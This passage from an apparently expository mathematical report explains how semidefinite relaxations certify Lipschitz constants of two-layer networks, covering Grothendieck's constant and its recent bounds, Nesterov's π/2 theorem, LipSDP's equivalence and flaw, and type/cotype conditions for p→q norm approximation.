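Applied to [A, Ae], the relaxation has one unit vector for each input, one for each hidden unit and one for the extra sign. Half its optimum is an upper bound U on the formal constant, and Wang and colleagues proved that

formal constant ≤ U ≤ K_G·(formal constant)

for every two-layer network. A network with 784 inputs and 256 hidden units needs 1,041 vectors. Its size affects the cost of the computation but not the factor.

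For the network with two hidden units from the previous section, the three columns are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). If v1, v2 and v3 are the vectors for the columns, the bound is

U = ½ × maximum of (‖v1 + v2 + 2v3‖ + ‖v1 − v2‖).

The best v3 points in the direction of v1 + v2, which makes the first term 2 + ‖v1 + v2‖. It remains to maximize ‖v1 + v2‖ + ‖v1 − v2‖, and the maximum is 2√2 as before. So U = ½(2 + 2√2) = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414, which is 1.207 times the formal constant of 2. At the input (1, 0), the certified ℓ∞ radius is 2/2.414 = 0.83, compared with the exact radius of 1 and the 0.5 obtained by multiplying the layer constants.

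A solver that stops before reaching the exact maximum may return a number that is too small to be a sound bound. The dual problem avoids this. Let B be the symmetric matrix for which the relaxed sum equals Σ Bij·Xij. If λ1, λ2, … are numbers for which diag(λ) − B has no negative eigenvalue, then the relaxed sum is at most λ1 + λ2 + …, because X has ones on its diagonal. Any such list gives a sound bound, though how tight it is depends on the list. In the two-unit network, with the two inputs first and the three columns after them, λ = (1 + √½, √½, √½, √½, 1) works. Half its sum is 1 + √2, which confirms that U is no larger.

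In the worst case, networks do no better than arbitrary matrices, even though the last column of [A, Ae] is always the sum of the others. If a network has the matrix [A, −A], as in the earlier reduction, the columns sum to zero, so the extra column is zero. The relaxation then assigns opposite vectors to each column of A and its negative, and its value is SDP(A). The formal constant is ‖A‖∞→1, so the network's ratio is the same as the matrix's, and some networks have ratios as close to K_G as any matrix does.

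Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used essentially this program in 2018. We can see the connection by writing the formal constant as the largest value of ⟨s, Ay⟩, where s is a vector of m signs and y is the vector of slopes. Replacing the n slopes with n + 1 signs, as in the previous section, gives a problem in m + n + 1 signs. Replacing all of these signs with unit vectors gives the relaxation of [A, Ae].

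Wang and colleagues compared the two formulations and found them essentially the same, but the two groups proved different things. Raghunathan and colleagues treated the relaxation as a heuristic for a hard quadratic problem. It gave valid upper bounds on the formal constant, but nobody knew how loose they might be. Grothendieck's inequality shows that these bounds, too, are at most K_G times the formal constant. So if the optimum of the 2018 program is more than K_G times a network's true Lipschitz constant, some of the excess must come from letting the slopes vary independently.

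Rounding the solver's vectors also gives an actual assignment of slopes, and the ℓ1 norm of the resulting gradient is a lower bound on the formal constant. Dividing U by this lower bound gives an upper bound on the overestimation factor for that particular network, which may be far below K_G. In the two-unit network, plain hyperplane rounding finds slopes that attain 2, so we learn that the ratio is 1.207 without checking every corner of the cube.

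### How large is K_G?

Grothendieck asked for the exact value of K_G in 1953, and it is still unknown. A lower bound requires a matrix, or a sequence of matrices, for which the relaxation is much larger than the norm. Grothendieck found examples whose ratios approach π/2, or about 1.571. Symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues cannot exceed that ratio, so a better bound required other kinds of matrices. Davie in 1984 and Reeds in 1991 independently used operators on high-dimensional Gaussian space to raise the lower bound to 1.6769. This was the best lower bound until March 2026, when Heilman raised it by 10⁻²⁶ in *A Lower Bound for Grothendieck's Constant* (2026) and Jones and Malavolta raised it by 10⁻¹² in *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie-Reeds' Bound* (2026).

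In 2011, Braverman and colleagues disproved Krivine's conjecture that no rounding method could give a better upper bound than his. They project each vector onto a random plane and take its sign from a carefully chosen partition of that plane into positive and negative regions, rather than from the side of a random hyperplane on which the vector falls. The expected product of two signs is then a function H of the inner product, different from (2/π)·arcsin. Tensor powers can cancel H in the same way, as long as the coefficients of its inverse series, suitably scaled, have absolute values that add up to 1. The team proved that K_G is strictly below Krivine's bound but chose not to state by how much.

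In June 2026, Heilman's *An Upper Bound on Grothendieck's Constant* (2026) and, independently, *The Grothendieck Constant is Less Than π/(2 log(1+√2)) − 10⁻⁵* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave explicit improvements of about 10⁻⁵ to the upper bound. Larger improvements followed within months. *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2026) lowered the upper bound to 1.7819 by letting the number of projected dimensions grow without limit.

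Saha and colleagues' lower bound on K_G, 6π/11 or about 1.7136, relies on an earlier theorem of Naor and Regev that mixtures of Krivine-type roundings can give upper bounds arbitrarily close to K_G. Any value that none of these upper bounds can go below is therefore a lower bound on K_G. To find such a value, they study the first two terms of the series (π/2)·H(t) = b1·t + b3·t³ + …. A rounding works best when b1 is large and the later terms are small, because the tensor construction has to cancel everything beyond the linear term. They proved that b3 is always at least 2·b1 − 11/6, so b3 must be positive once b1 exceeds 11/12. Plain hyperplane rounding, with b1 = 1 and b3 = 1/6, meets this limit exactly. It follows that no rounding of this kind can prove an upper bound below (π/2)/(11/12) = 6π/11.

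Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026) proved the narrowest range for K_G, between 1.773 and 1.7799, in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*. They showed that finding the best rounding and finding the worst matrix are dual problems with the same optimum, and searched for both together. The search suggests a value near 1.779, but they could not certify the best candidates it found. Proving that a matrix has a large ratio requires proving that no choice of signs does well on it, which is in general as hard as the certification problem that the relaxation was meant to avoid. Peng (2026) used a different rounding function to prove a slightly smaller upper bound of 1.77987 in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality*. This improved on the bound that Peng (2026) had proved a month earlier in *A computer-assisted upper bound of 1.7813 for the real Grothendieck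 constant*.

| Date | Work | Lower bound | Upper bound | Share of the radius guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Grothendieck | 1.5707 | 2.3013 | 43.5% |
| 1974 | Rietz | – | 2.261 | 44.2% |
| 1977 | Krivine | – | 1.7822 | 56.11% |
| 1984, 1991 | Davie; Reeds | 1.6769 | – | – |
| August 2026 | Saha and colleagues | 1.7135 | 1.7819 | 56.12% |
| September 2026 | Peng | – | 1.7813 | 56.14% |
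| October 2026 | Heilman and colleagues | 1.773 | 1.7799 | 56.18% |

The last column is 1 divided by the upper bound, as a share of the radius that the formal constant would certify.

The newest bounds depend on long computer calculations. Heilman and colleagues reduced their proof to thousands of numerical inequalities and used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, for the search and the certification, though they checked the certificates themselves. Some caution is reasonable because, according to Peng's September paper, the proposers of an earlier claim of 1.7802 withdrew it. The upper bound near 1.78 now has two proofs that use different rounding functions, so a single error is less likely to invalidate it than the lower bound of 1.773, which has only one proof.

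The exact value of K_G matters little for certificates. Progress since 1977 has raised the guaranteed share of the radius by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the lower bound of 1.773 is correct, future progress on K_G can raise that share to at most 56.4%. The improved rounding methods do not change the certificates either, because the solver still returns the same number U and only our knowledge of its worst-case error improves.

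### Could another algorithm do better?

K_G is by definition the worst ratio of this relaxation, so a stronger guarantee would require a different algorithm. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below π/2 unless P = NP. This follows from a 2017 result by Briët and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, that approximating the ∞→2 norm within a factor below √(π/2) is NP-hard.

To connect the two norms, take any matrix C and form CᵀC. For any sign vectors x and y,

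⟨x, CᵀCy⟩ = ⟨Cx, Cy⟩ ≤ ‖Cx‖2·‖Cy‖2 ≤ (‖C‖∞→2)².

Choosing x = y to be the sign vector that maximizes ‖Cx‖2 makes all of these equal, so the ∞→1 norm of CᵀC is the square of the ∞→2 norm of C. An algorithm that approximated ∞→1 norms within a factor K could therefore be applied to CᵀC, and the square root of its output would approximate the ∞→2 norm of C within a factor √K. If K were below π/2, then √K would be below √(π/2), which the 2017 result rules out.

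The evidence of hardness for factors between π/2 and K_G comes from the Unique Games Conjecture. Raghavendra and Steurer proved in 2009 that, if the conjecture is true, approximating the ∞→1 norm within any constant below K_G is NP-hard. Braverman and colleagues describe the reduction as a polynomial-time method that makes a single call to any algorithm with a factor below K_G and solves the constraint problem conjectured to be NP-hard. Raghavendra and Steurer constructed it without knowing the value of K_G.

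Both results also apply to certificates, because every ∞→1 norm is the formal constant of some two-layer network. If a polynomial-time method always certified more than 63.7% of the radius given by the formal constant, its factor would be below π/2 and P would equal NP. Assuming P ≠ NP, a polynomial-time method that guaranteed between 56.4% and 63.7% of that radius would refute the Unique Games Conjecture. If the proof of the conjecture announced in October 2026 is correct, no polynomial-time method can achieve a better constant factor than the semidefinite relaxation unless P = NP.

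## Why is the factor smaller, and exactly known, for ℓ2 perturbations?

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so for ℓ2 perturbations the gradient is also measured in the ℓ2 norm. The formal constant of a two-layer network is then half the ∞→2 norm of the matrix C = [A, Ae]. Computing this norm exactly is still NP-hard, but the semidefinite relaxation overestimates it by a factor of at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.253, compared with about 1.78 for ℓ∞. The factor is smaller partly because the squared norm is a quadratic form that never takes negative values, so plain hyperplane rounding guarantees a factor of π/2 for the squared norm. Taking the square root reduces this to √(π/2).

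### Nesterov's π/2 theorem

Let c1, …, cN be the columns of C, where N = n + 1. For any signs t1, …, tN,

‖Ct‖2² = ‖t1c1 + … + tNcN‖2² = Σ Mij·ti·tj, with Mij = ⟨ci, cj⟩.

The sum is a squared length for every real vector t, so it is never negative. Matrices M with this property are called positive semidefinite. The relaxation again puts unit vectors in place of the signs:

SDP(M) = maximum of Σ Mij·⟨vi, vj⟩ over all unit vectors v1, …, vN.

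The ∞→1 norm needed one vector for each row and one for each column, but here the columns are enough. A network with 784 inputs and 256 hidden units needs 257 vectors instead of 1,041.

Yurii Nesterov proved in 1998 that

SDP(M) ≤ (π/2)·(‖C‖∞→2)².

This is an algorithmic form of the little Grothendieck inequality, which Rietz essentially proved in 1974, according to *Improving the constant in Nesterov's π/2-theorem* (Hildebrand, 2021). The proof is shorter than Krivine's, and *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives it in full.

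Write Xij for ⟨vi, vj⟩ at the optimum and round the vectors with a random hyperplane. By the arcsine identity, the expected value of ti·tj is (2/π)·arcsin Xij. All the coefficients in the power series of the arcsine are positive:

arcsin x = x + x³/6 + 3x⁵/40 + …

The expected value of Σ Mij·ti·tj is therefore 2/π times

Σ Mij·Xij + (1/6)·Σ Mij·Xij³ + (3/40)·Σ Mij·Xij⁵ + …

The first sum is SDP(M), and the others are nonnegative. Xij^k is the inner product of the tensor powers vi⊗k and vj⊗k, so Σ Mij·Xij^k = Σ ⟨ci, cj⟩·⟨vi⊗k, vj⊗k⟩, which is the squared length of the vector Σ ci⊗vi⊗k. The expected value is therefore at least (2/π)·SDP(M). Some choice of signs achieves at least this expected value, which proves the theorem.

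For a positive semidefinite matrix, the arcsine's higher-order terms can only help, so Krivine's transformation of the vectors is not needed.

### The guarantee for a network

The certificate uses U = ½·√SDP(M). Taking square roots in Nesterov's theorem gives

formal constant ≤ U ≤ √(π/2)·(formal constant),

as Wang and colleagues proved. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore at least 79.8% of the radius that the formal constant would certify, whatever the number of inputs or hidden units.

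In the example with two hidden units, the columns of C are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). Their squared lengths are 2, 2 and 4, and their pairwise inner products are 0, 2 and 2. Because no inner product is negative, the relaxed sum is largest when all three vectors vi are equal. The sum is then 2 + 2 + 4 + 2·(0 + 2 + 2) = 16, so U = ½·√16 = 2, which is the exact formal constant. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the relaxation gave 2.414 on the same network.

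When the solution is rounded to check the bound on a particular network, a single random draw may be unlucky. Gasnikov and colleagues show that a draw reaches a fraction 2/π − η of SDP(M) with probability at least η/(1 − 2/π + η). For η = 0.01 this probability is about 2.7%, so 170 draws are enough for at least one to succeed with probability 99%.

### Worst cases and low-rank solutions

We know the exact constant because explicit examples approach it. These examples use n unit vectors c1, …, cn, spread evenly over the sphere in k dimensions, as the columns of a matrix. We can make ‖Σ ti·ci‖2 large by picking a direction v and setting each ti to the sign of ⟨ci, v⟩. The resulting length is n times the average of |⟨ci, v⟩|. In the relaxation, the choice vi = ci is optimal and gives Σ⟨ci, cj⟩² = n²/k, whose square root is n/√k.

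Gasnikov and colleagues work out the case k = 2, with the vectors on a semicircle. For large n, the norm is close to 2n/π and the relaxation gives n/√2, so the ratio is about 1.11. When the dimension k is large, √k·⟨ci, v⟩ behaves like a standard Gaussian, whose mean absolute value is γ1 = √(2/π), and the ratio approaches 1/γ1 = √(π/2). The [A, −A] construction turns each of these matrices into a network, so a better analysis of the relaxation cannot raise the 79.8% guarantee.

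The examples need many dimensions to get close to the limit, and Hildebrand proved that this is unavoidable. If the optimal vectors v1, …, vN span only k dimensions, the matrix X has rank k and the relaxation is more accurate:

| Rank k | Largest ratio for the squared norm | Factor for the Lipschitz constant | Share of the radius guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | π²/8 ≈ 1.234 | 1.111 | 90.0% |
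| 3 | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 | 1.155 | 86.6% |
| 4 | 9π²/64 ≈ 1.388 | 1.178 | 84.9% |
| 6 | 75π²/512 ≈ 1.446 | 1.202 | 83.2% |
| no limit | π/2 ≈ 1.571 | 1.253 | 79.8% |

The improvement comes from the higher-order terms that Nesterov's proof discards. In two dimensions, the expected product of two signs at an angle θ is

1 − 2θ/π = (8/π²)·(cos θ + cos 3θ/9 + cos 5θ/25 + …).

The numbers cos 3θ are the inner products of the vectors obtained by tripling every angle, so these terms also contribute a non-negative amount to the sum. Keeping only the first term leaves 8/π² ≈ 0.81 of SDP(M), instead of 2/π ≈ 0.64. Hildebrand does the same in k dimensions, with Gegenbauer polynomials in place of cosines. His constants match the ratios of the sphere examples, so they are the best possible for each rank.

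For a network with few inputs, the rank is always small. At the optimum, each vi is parallel to Σ⟨ci, cj⟩·vj, a linear function of the m-dimensional vector ci, so the vectors span at most m dimensions. A network with two inputs is therefore guaranteed 90% of the radius. For networks with many inputs, Hildebrand's other limit is more useful, which is that some optimal solution has a rank k with k(k + 1)/2 ≤ N. With 256 hidden units, this rank is at most 22, which raises the guaranteed share only from 79.8% to 80.7%. Larger gains require the solution for a particular network to have low rank.

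### Why no efficient algorithm does better

Briët, Regev and Saket (2014) proved in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* that approximating the ∞→2 norm within a factor below √(π/2) is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method that always certified more than 79.8% of the formal ℓ2 radius would therefore prove P = NP. Khot and Naor had found the same threshold in 2009, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture.

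The argument starts from a labelling problem on a graph. Each vertex receives one of n labels, and each edge has a condition on the labels at its ends. It is NP-hard to distinguish a graph where some labelling meets every condition from one where every labelling meets only a tiny fraction of them. Briët and colleagues convert the graph into a matrix whose 2→1 norm is large in the first case and small in the second. By duality, this norm equals the ∞→2 norm of the transpose.

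The input to the matrix is a vector a for each vertex, with one entry per label. Linear equations make the vectors at the two ends of an edge compatible. The matrix sends a to all the sums ±a1 ± a2 ± … ± an, and the scaled ℓ1 norm of the output is the average of their absolute values. If a encodes a single label, with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0, the average is exactly 1. If a has ℓ2 norm 1 but is spread over many small entries, the sums are nearly Gaussian and the average is only about √(2/π).

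A labelling that meets every condition therefore gives a norm of at least 1. A norm clearly above √(2/π) requires many vertices to have vectors with a few large entries. Picking a label at random from the large entries at each of these vertices then meets a fixed fraction of the conditions, so the graph cannot be of the second kind. The ratio between the two cases is √(π/2), the factor that the relaxation achieves.

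### LipSDP

LipSDP, a widely used method for ℓ2 certificates, looks quite different. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) derived it in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* from inequalities about the activation function, without mentioning matrix norms of this kind.

Take two inputs that differ by δ. Let pi = ⟨wi, δ⟩ be the difference in what hidden unit i receives, and let qi be the difference in its output. The slope of a ReLU unit between any two points is from 0 to 1, so qi lies between 0 and pi. A single quadratic inequality expresses this:

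qi(pi − qi) ≥ 0.

The network's output changes by Σ ui·qi. LipSDP searches for the smallest ρ for which some non-negative weights λi satisfy

ρ‖δ‖2² − (Σ ui·qi)² ≥ Σ λi·qi(pi − qi)

for all vectors δ and q, including those that no pair of inputs produces. For an actual pair of inputs, the right-hand side is non-negative, so the output changes by at most √ρ·‖δ‖2. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic form in δ and q that must never be negative. Its matrix depends linearly on ρ and the λi, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program.

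Wang and colleagues showed that this program is the dual of a relaxation of the formal-constant problem. On five trained networks with 8 to 256 hidden units, the program returned the same values as the relaxation of the ∞→2 norm. We can prove the equality directly by rewriting both programs in terms of a variance.

For LipSDP, the hardest δ for a given q is Σ λi·qi·wi/(2ρ). Substitute it, and write qi = ui·yi/λi and si = ui²/λi. The condition becomes

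‖Ay‖2² ≤ 4ρ·(Σ si·yi² − (Σ si·yi)²) for every vector y.

Setting every yi to 1 shows that the si add up to at most 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. Let Y be a random number that equals yi with probability si, and 0 with the remaining probability. The bracket is then the variance of Y, and the condition is ‖Ay‖2² ≤ 4ρ·Var(Y). If all the slopes yi are between 0 and 1, the variance is at most ¼, so ‖Ay‖2² is at most ρ, which is why √ρ bounds the formal constant.

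For the relaxation, use the dual problem from the ℓ∞ case. If diag(d) − M has no negative eigenvalue, then SDP(M) is at most D = d1 + … + dN, and the smallest possible D equals SDP(M). The eigenvalue condition states that

‖At + τAe‖2² ≤ d1·t1² + … + dn·tn² + dN·τ² for every t and τ.

Substituting t = 2y − τe turns the left-hand side into 4‖Ay‖2² and the right-hand side into D times the expected value of (2Y − τ)², where Y equals yi with probability di/D and 0 with probability dN/D. The minimum of the right-hand side over τ is 4D·Var(Y), so the condition is ‖Ay‖2² ≤ D·Var(Y). This is LipSDP's condition with D = 4ρ, so the bounds √ρ and U = ½·√D are equal.

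In the two-unit network, the probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½ work with ρ = 4, because 16·Var(Y) − ‖Ay‖2² equals (y1 − y2)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore also returns the exact constant, 2. On every two-layer network, LipSDP overestimates the constant by at most 25.3%. Neither Fazlyab and colleagues' derivation nor their experiments establish this bound.

This result is for LipSDP-Neuron, the version with one weight per hidden unit. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed adding a weight for every pair of units, which raises the number of weights from 256 to 32,896 for 256 hidden units. The tighter version, LipSDP-Network, relies on the inequality

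(qi − qj)·((pi − pj) − (qi − qj)) ≥ 0,

which they justified by noting that all units have the same activation function. But the inequality is false. Suppose that one ReLU unit's input rises from 0 to 1 while another's rises from −2 to −1. Then pi − pj = 0 and qi − qj = 1, so the left-hand side is −1.

The error can make the bound useless. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2) rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 2, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The inputs to both units change by the same amount, and the false inequality forces their outputs to change equally too. LipSDP-Network then accepts every positive ρ, as if f were constant, while LipSDP-Neuron returns 1. Wang and colleagues report that Pauli and colleagues showed in 2022 that LipSDP-Network does not give a valid upper bound. Fazlyab and colleagues had found its results almost equal to a lower bound on the true constant, but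 that agreement does not prove that the results are upper bounds.

### Representations that limit ℓ∞ perturbations

The ∞→2 norm also appears when an attacker has an ℓ∞ budget but a later stage of the system measures distance in ℓ2. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) studies this for principal component analysis, which projects data onto a low-dimensional subspace while losing as little of the data as possible. If Π is the projection matrix, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can move the projected point by up to κε in Euclidean distance, where κ = ‖Π‖∞→2.

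By duality, κ is the largest ℓ1 norm of any vector of length 1 in the subspace. For m input coordinates, it lies between 1 and √m. A line along one coordinate axis has κ = 1, while the line on which all coordinates are equal has κ = √m. A subspace is therefore robust if and only if all its vectors concentrate on relatively few coordinates.

Awasthi and colleagues look for a subspace that has a small κ and loses little of the data. Their polynomial-time algorithm finds a subspace of at most the permitted dimension whose κ and squared error are each within a constant factor of those of any robust subspace. It uses the relation κ² = ‖Π‖∞→1, which holds for projections. Removing eigenvectors from a positive semidefinite matrix cannot increase its ∞→1 norm, though it can increase its ∞→2 norm. The algorithm can therefore solve a convex relaxation, keep only the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues,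 and still control κ. With one setting of the trade-off, κ is at most √π ≈ 1.77 times the target and the squared error is at most three times the target. Part of the loss in κ is the factor √(π/2) from Nesterov's theorem, which efficient algorithms cannot avoid even for projection matrices.

The same κ controls how much tampering with the training data the method tolerates. For data points of length 1, Awasthi and colleagues can recover a good subspace even if every coordinate of every point is off by somewhat less than 1/κ, whereas ordinary principal component analysis can fail once the errors reach about 1/√m.

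In experiments on CIFAR-10 images, 200-dimensional subspaces kept more than 99% of the signal in each colour channel and had κ between 19 and 21, compared with √1024 = 32 for no projection. This reduces κ by a factor of about 1.6. The factor could not have exceeded 2.3 at this dimension, because the projection of a random sign vector has an average squared length of 200, so κ is at least √200 ≈ 14.1. The coordinates in this experiment are frequency coefficients, so the ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each coefficient, not each pixel.

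*Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) applies the idea to neural networks. If a classifier f takes the projected input Πx and has a certified ℓ2 radius R there, the whole system has a certified ℓ∞ radius of R/κ at x. Without a projection, κ is √m, which gives the lossy conversion between norms from the start of the report. Computing κ is NP-hard, but an upper bound is enough for a sound certificate, and the semidefinite relaxation gives one that is at most 25.3% too high. The method chooses Π with a heuristic based on sparse principal component analysis, so it may miss the most robust subspace, but a poor choice of Π only makes the certified radius smaller.

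## Which pairs of norms admit a constant factor, and what property of the norms decides it?

A polynomial-time algorithm approximates ‖A‖p→q within a constant factor, for matrices of every size, whenever p ≥ 2 ≥ q. Grothendieck's case, p = ∞ and q = 1, is the extreme case. For a two-layer network under ℓr perturbations, p is always ∞ and q is r*, so the condition becomes r ≥ 2. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results of the last two sections are the endpoints of this range. An approximation is the best we can expect, because Steinberg proved that exact computation is NP-hard whenever p > q, as *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) recounts.

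The number 2 comes from Euclidean geometry. A constant factor exists in this region because the norms have cotype 2, a property they share with Euclidean length.

### Type 2 and cotype 2

If we add vectors x1, …, xk in Euclidean space with independent random signs εi = ±1, the squared length of the sum is Σ‖xi‖² plus cross terms 2εiεj⟨xi, xj⟩. Each cross term averages to zero, so the mean squared length is exactly Σ‖xi‖².

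In another norm the two sides can differ, in either direction. The type-2 constant T2(X) of a normed space X is the smallest T for which

E‖Σ εi·xi‖² ≤ T²·Σ‖xi‖²

for every finite list of vectors. The cotype-2 constant C2(X) is the smallest C for which

Σ‖xi‖² ≤ C²·E‖Σ εi·xi‖².

Random sums can be much longer than in Euclidean space if the type-2 constant is large, and much shorter if the cotype-2 constant is large. Both constants equal 1 only if the norm comes from an inner product.

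The standard basis vectors e1, …, en show that the type-2 constant T2 of ℓ1 and the cotype-2 constant C2 of ℓ∞ grow with the dimension n. Each vector has norm 1 in both spaces, so the root of the sum of their squared norms is √n. Every signed sum of them has entries ±1, so its norm is n in ℓ1 and 1 in ℓ∞. Therefore T2 is at least n/√n = √n for ℓ1, and C2 is at least √n for ℓ∞.

The other two constants are much smaller. In ℓ1, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have norm 2, and so does every signed sum of them. The cotype-2 constant is therefore at least √(8/4) = √2, and no list of vectors in ℓ1 requires a larger one, in any dimension.

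The type-2 constant of ℓ∞ grows slowly with the dimension. With 2^k coordinates, one for each pattern of k signs, we can let x_i be the vector that lists the i-th sign of every pattern. Each x_i has norm 1. For any choice of signs ε, the sum Σ ε_i x_i equals k at the coordinate for that pattern, so its norm is always k, whereas the root-mean-square norm for unit vectors in Euclidean space would be √k. T2 is therefore at least √k, the square root of the base-2 logarithm of the dimension.

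Bhattiprolu, Lee and Naor (2022), in *A Framework for Quadratic Form Maximization over Convex Sets through Non-Convex Relaxations*, give the growth rates for every ℓp norm in n dimensions, up to constant factors:

| Norm | Type-2 constant | Cotype-2 constant |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp with 1 ≤ p ≤ 2 | n^(1/p − 1/2) | bounded |
| ℓp with 2 ≤ p ≤ ∞ | √min(p, log n) | n^(1/2 − 1/p) |

Type and cotype are related by the duality inequality C2(X*) ≤ T2(X), where X* is the space with the dual norm. To prove it, for any vectors zi in X* we can choose xi in X with ‖xi‖ = ‖zi‖ and ⟨zi, xi⟩ = ‖zi‖². The cross terms average out again, so the mean of ⟨Σ εi·zi, Σ εi·xi⟩ is Σ‖zi‖². This mean is at most the product of the root mean square norms of Σ εi·zi and Σ εi·xi, and the second of these norms is at most T2(X)·√Σ‖zi‖². Dividing by √Σ‖zi‖² gives the inequality.

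The converse fails because T2(X) can grow with the dimension n even when C2(X*) stays bounded, though it can exceed C2(X*) by at most a factor of order log n. For example, the type-2 constant of ℓ∞ grows like √log n, while its dual, ℓ1, has a cotype-2 constant of √2. This small difference determines whether the general theory covers Grothendieck's inequality.

### Factorization through Hilbert space

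Let A be a matrix that maps a space X to a space Y. A factorization through Hilbert space writes A as GF, where F maps X into a Euclidean space and G maps that Euclidean space to Y. (Hilbert spaces include the infinite-dimensional version, which matrices do not need.) For every x,

‖Ax‖Y ≤ ‖G‖·‖Fx‖2 ≤ ‖G‖·‖F‖·‖x‖X,

so ‖G‖·‖F‖ is an upper bound on the operator norm of A. Anyone who has F and G, and can bound their norms, has a certificate. Write Φ(A) for the smallest possible value of ‖G‖·‖F‖/‖A‖, and Φ(X, Y) for the largest Φ(A) over all matrices from X to Y. If Φ(X, Y) is at most K in all dimensions, every matrix has a certificate of this form that overestimates its norm by at most a factor of K.

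Some maps have no good factorization through Euclidean space. Suppose that F maps ℓ1 in n dimensions into a Euclidean space, G maps back, and GF is the identity. A random signed sum of the basis vectors has ℓ1 norm n. In Euclidean space, the mean square length of a random signed sum equals the sum of the squared lengths of its terms, so the image under F has root mean square length at most ‖F‖·√n. Hence n ≤ ‖G‖·‖F‖·√n, and the identity map has Φ ≥ √n even though its norm is 1.

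The Kwapień–Maurey theorem, from the early 1970s, bounds the loss by

Φ(X, Y) ≤ T2(X)·C2(Y).

So a pair of norms admits a constant factor if random sums are not too long in the domain and not too short in the target. For ℓ∞ → ℓ1, this gives only a bound of order √log n, because of the type-2 constant of ℓ∞. Transposing the matrix leaves Φ unchanged and sometimes gives a better bound, but it doesn't help here because the transpose also maps ℓ∞ to ℓ1. A constant bound does hold for this pair, since Grothendieck proved in the 1950s that Φ(ℓ∞, ℓ1) ≤ K_G.

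Pisier's theorem of 1980 explains both results. For finite-dimensional spaces it states that

Φ(X, Y) ≤ (2·C2(X*)·C2(Y))^(3/2).

This bound uses the cotype of the domain's dual instead of the type of the domain. For ℓ∞ → ℓ1 both cotype-2 constants are √2, so the bound is 4^(3/2) = 8 in every dimension. This is much worse than K_G, but it does not rely on any special property of signs. Bhattiprolu, Lee and Naor state a sharper bound for large constants, which grows like the product of the two cotype constants times the logarithm of that product.

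For maps from ℓp to ℓq, the factor is constant when p ≥ 2 and q ≤ 2. The dual of the domain, ℓp*, has a bounded cotype-2 constant when p* ≤ 2, which means p ≥ 2, and the target has one when q ≤ 2. For a two-layer network, the domain is always the cube of slopes. Its dual, ℓ1, has a bounded cotype-2 constant, so only the norm that measures the gradient matters. That norm is ℓr*, and its cotype-2 constant is bounded exactly when r ≥ 2.

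### Nesterov's convex programme

Pisier's theorem guarantees that a good factorization exists, but an algorithm has to find one. Computing ‖F‖ and ‖G‖ for given matrices can itself be hard, since the ∞→2 norm is an example of such a computation. In the region p ≥ 2 ≥ q, a convex programme of Nesterov's from 1998 avoids both problems. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Approximating Operator Norms via Generalized Krivine Rounding*, write it as

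CP(A) = maximum of Σ Aij·⟨ui, vj⟩ subject to Σ‖ui‖^q* ≤ 1 and Σ‖vj‖^p ≤ 1.

If all the vectors are one-dimensional, this is the maximum of ⟨y, Ax⟩ over ‖y‖q* ≤ 1 and ‖x‖p ≤ 1, which is ‖A‖p→q. So CP(A) is an upper bound on ‖A‖p→q. For p = ∞ and q = 1, the constraints limit every vector to length at most 1, which gives the relaxation of the ∞→1 norm.

A solver works with the matrix X of inner products, whose diagonal entry Xjj is the squared length ‖vj‖². The constraint on the vj becomes Σ Xjj^(p/2) ≤ 1, which defines a convex set only if p ≥ 2. Likewise, the constraint on the ui defines a convex set only if q* ≥ 2, which means q ≤ 2. The programme is therefore convex exactly when q ≤ 2 ≤ p, which is also the region where Pisier's theorem gives a dimension-free bound.

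The dual programme produces the factorization. Look for non-negative numbers si and tj such that

2⟨y, Ax⟩ ≤ Σ si·yi² + Σ tj·xj² for all vectors x and y.

If ‖x‖p ≤ 1, the list of squares xj² has ℓp/2 norm at most 1. By the definition of the dual norm, Σ tj·xj² is then at most ‖t‖b, where b is the dual exponent of p/2. With a as the dual exponent of q*/2, this gives

‖A‖p→q ≤ ½(‖s‖a + ‖t‖b).

Every feasible pair s, t is thus a sound certificate, and the best pair attains CP(A). For p = ∞, b is 1 and ‖t‖b is the sum of the tj that appeared in the dual for ℓ∞ perturbations. The value of b is 2 for p = 4 and ∞ for p = 2.

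To factor A, let B be the matrix with entries Aij/√(si·tj), leaving out any zero rows and columns of A. The condition on s and t means that 2⟨y, Bx⟩ never exceeds ‖y‖2² + ‖x‖2², so the largest singular value of B is at most 1. A is then B multiplied on each side by a diagonal matrix. The norms of the diagonal matrices are √‖s‖a and √‖t‖b, and their product is at most the average of ‖s‖a and ‖t‖b. Therefore, by convex duality, if CP(A) is at most K·‖A‖p→q for every matrix A, then Φ(ℓp, ℓq) ≤ K.

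The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) shows how the loss shrinks as the norms approach ℓ2. The choice s = t = (√2, √2) is optimal for all three of these pairs:

| Norm | Exact value | CP(A) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞→1 | 2 | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 4→4/3 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 2→2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 |

The exact value for 4→4/3 occurs at a vector proportional to (1, 0.618), so a search over signs alone would miss it.

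### One constant for the whole region

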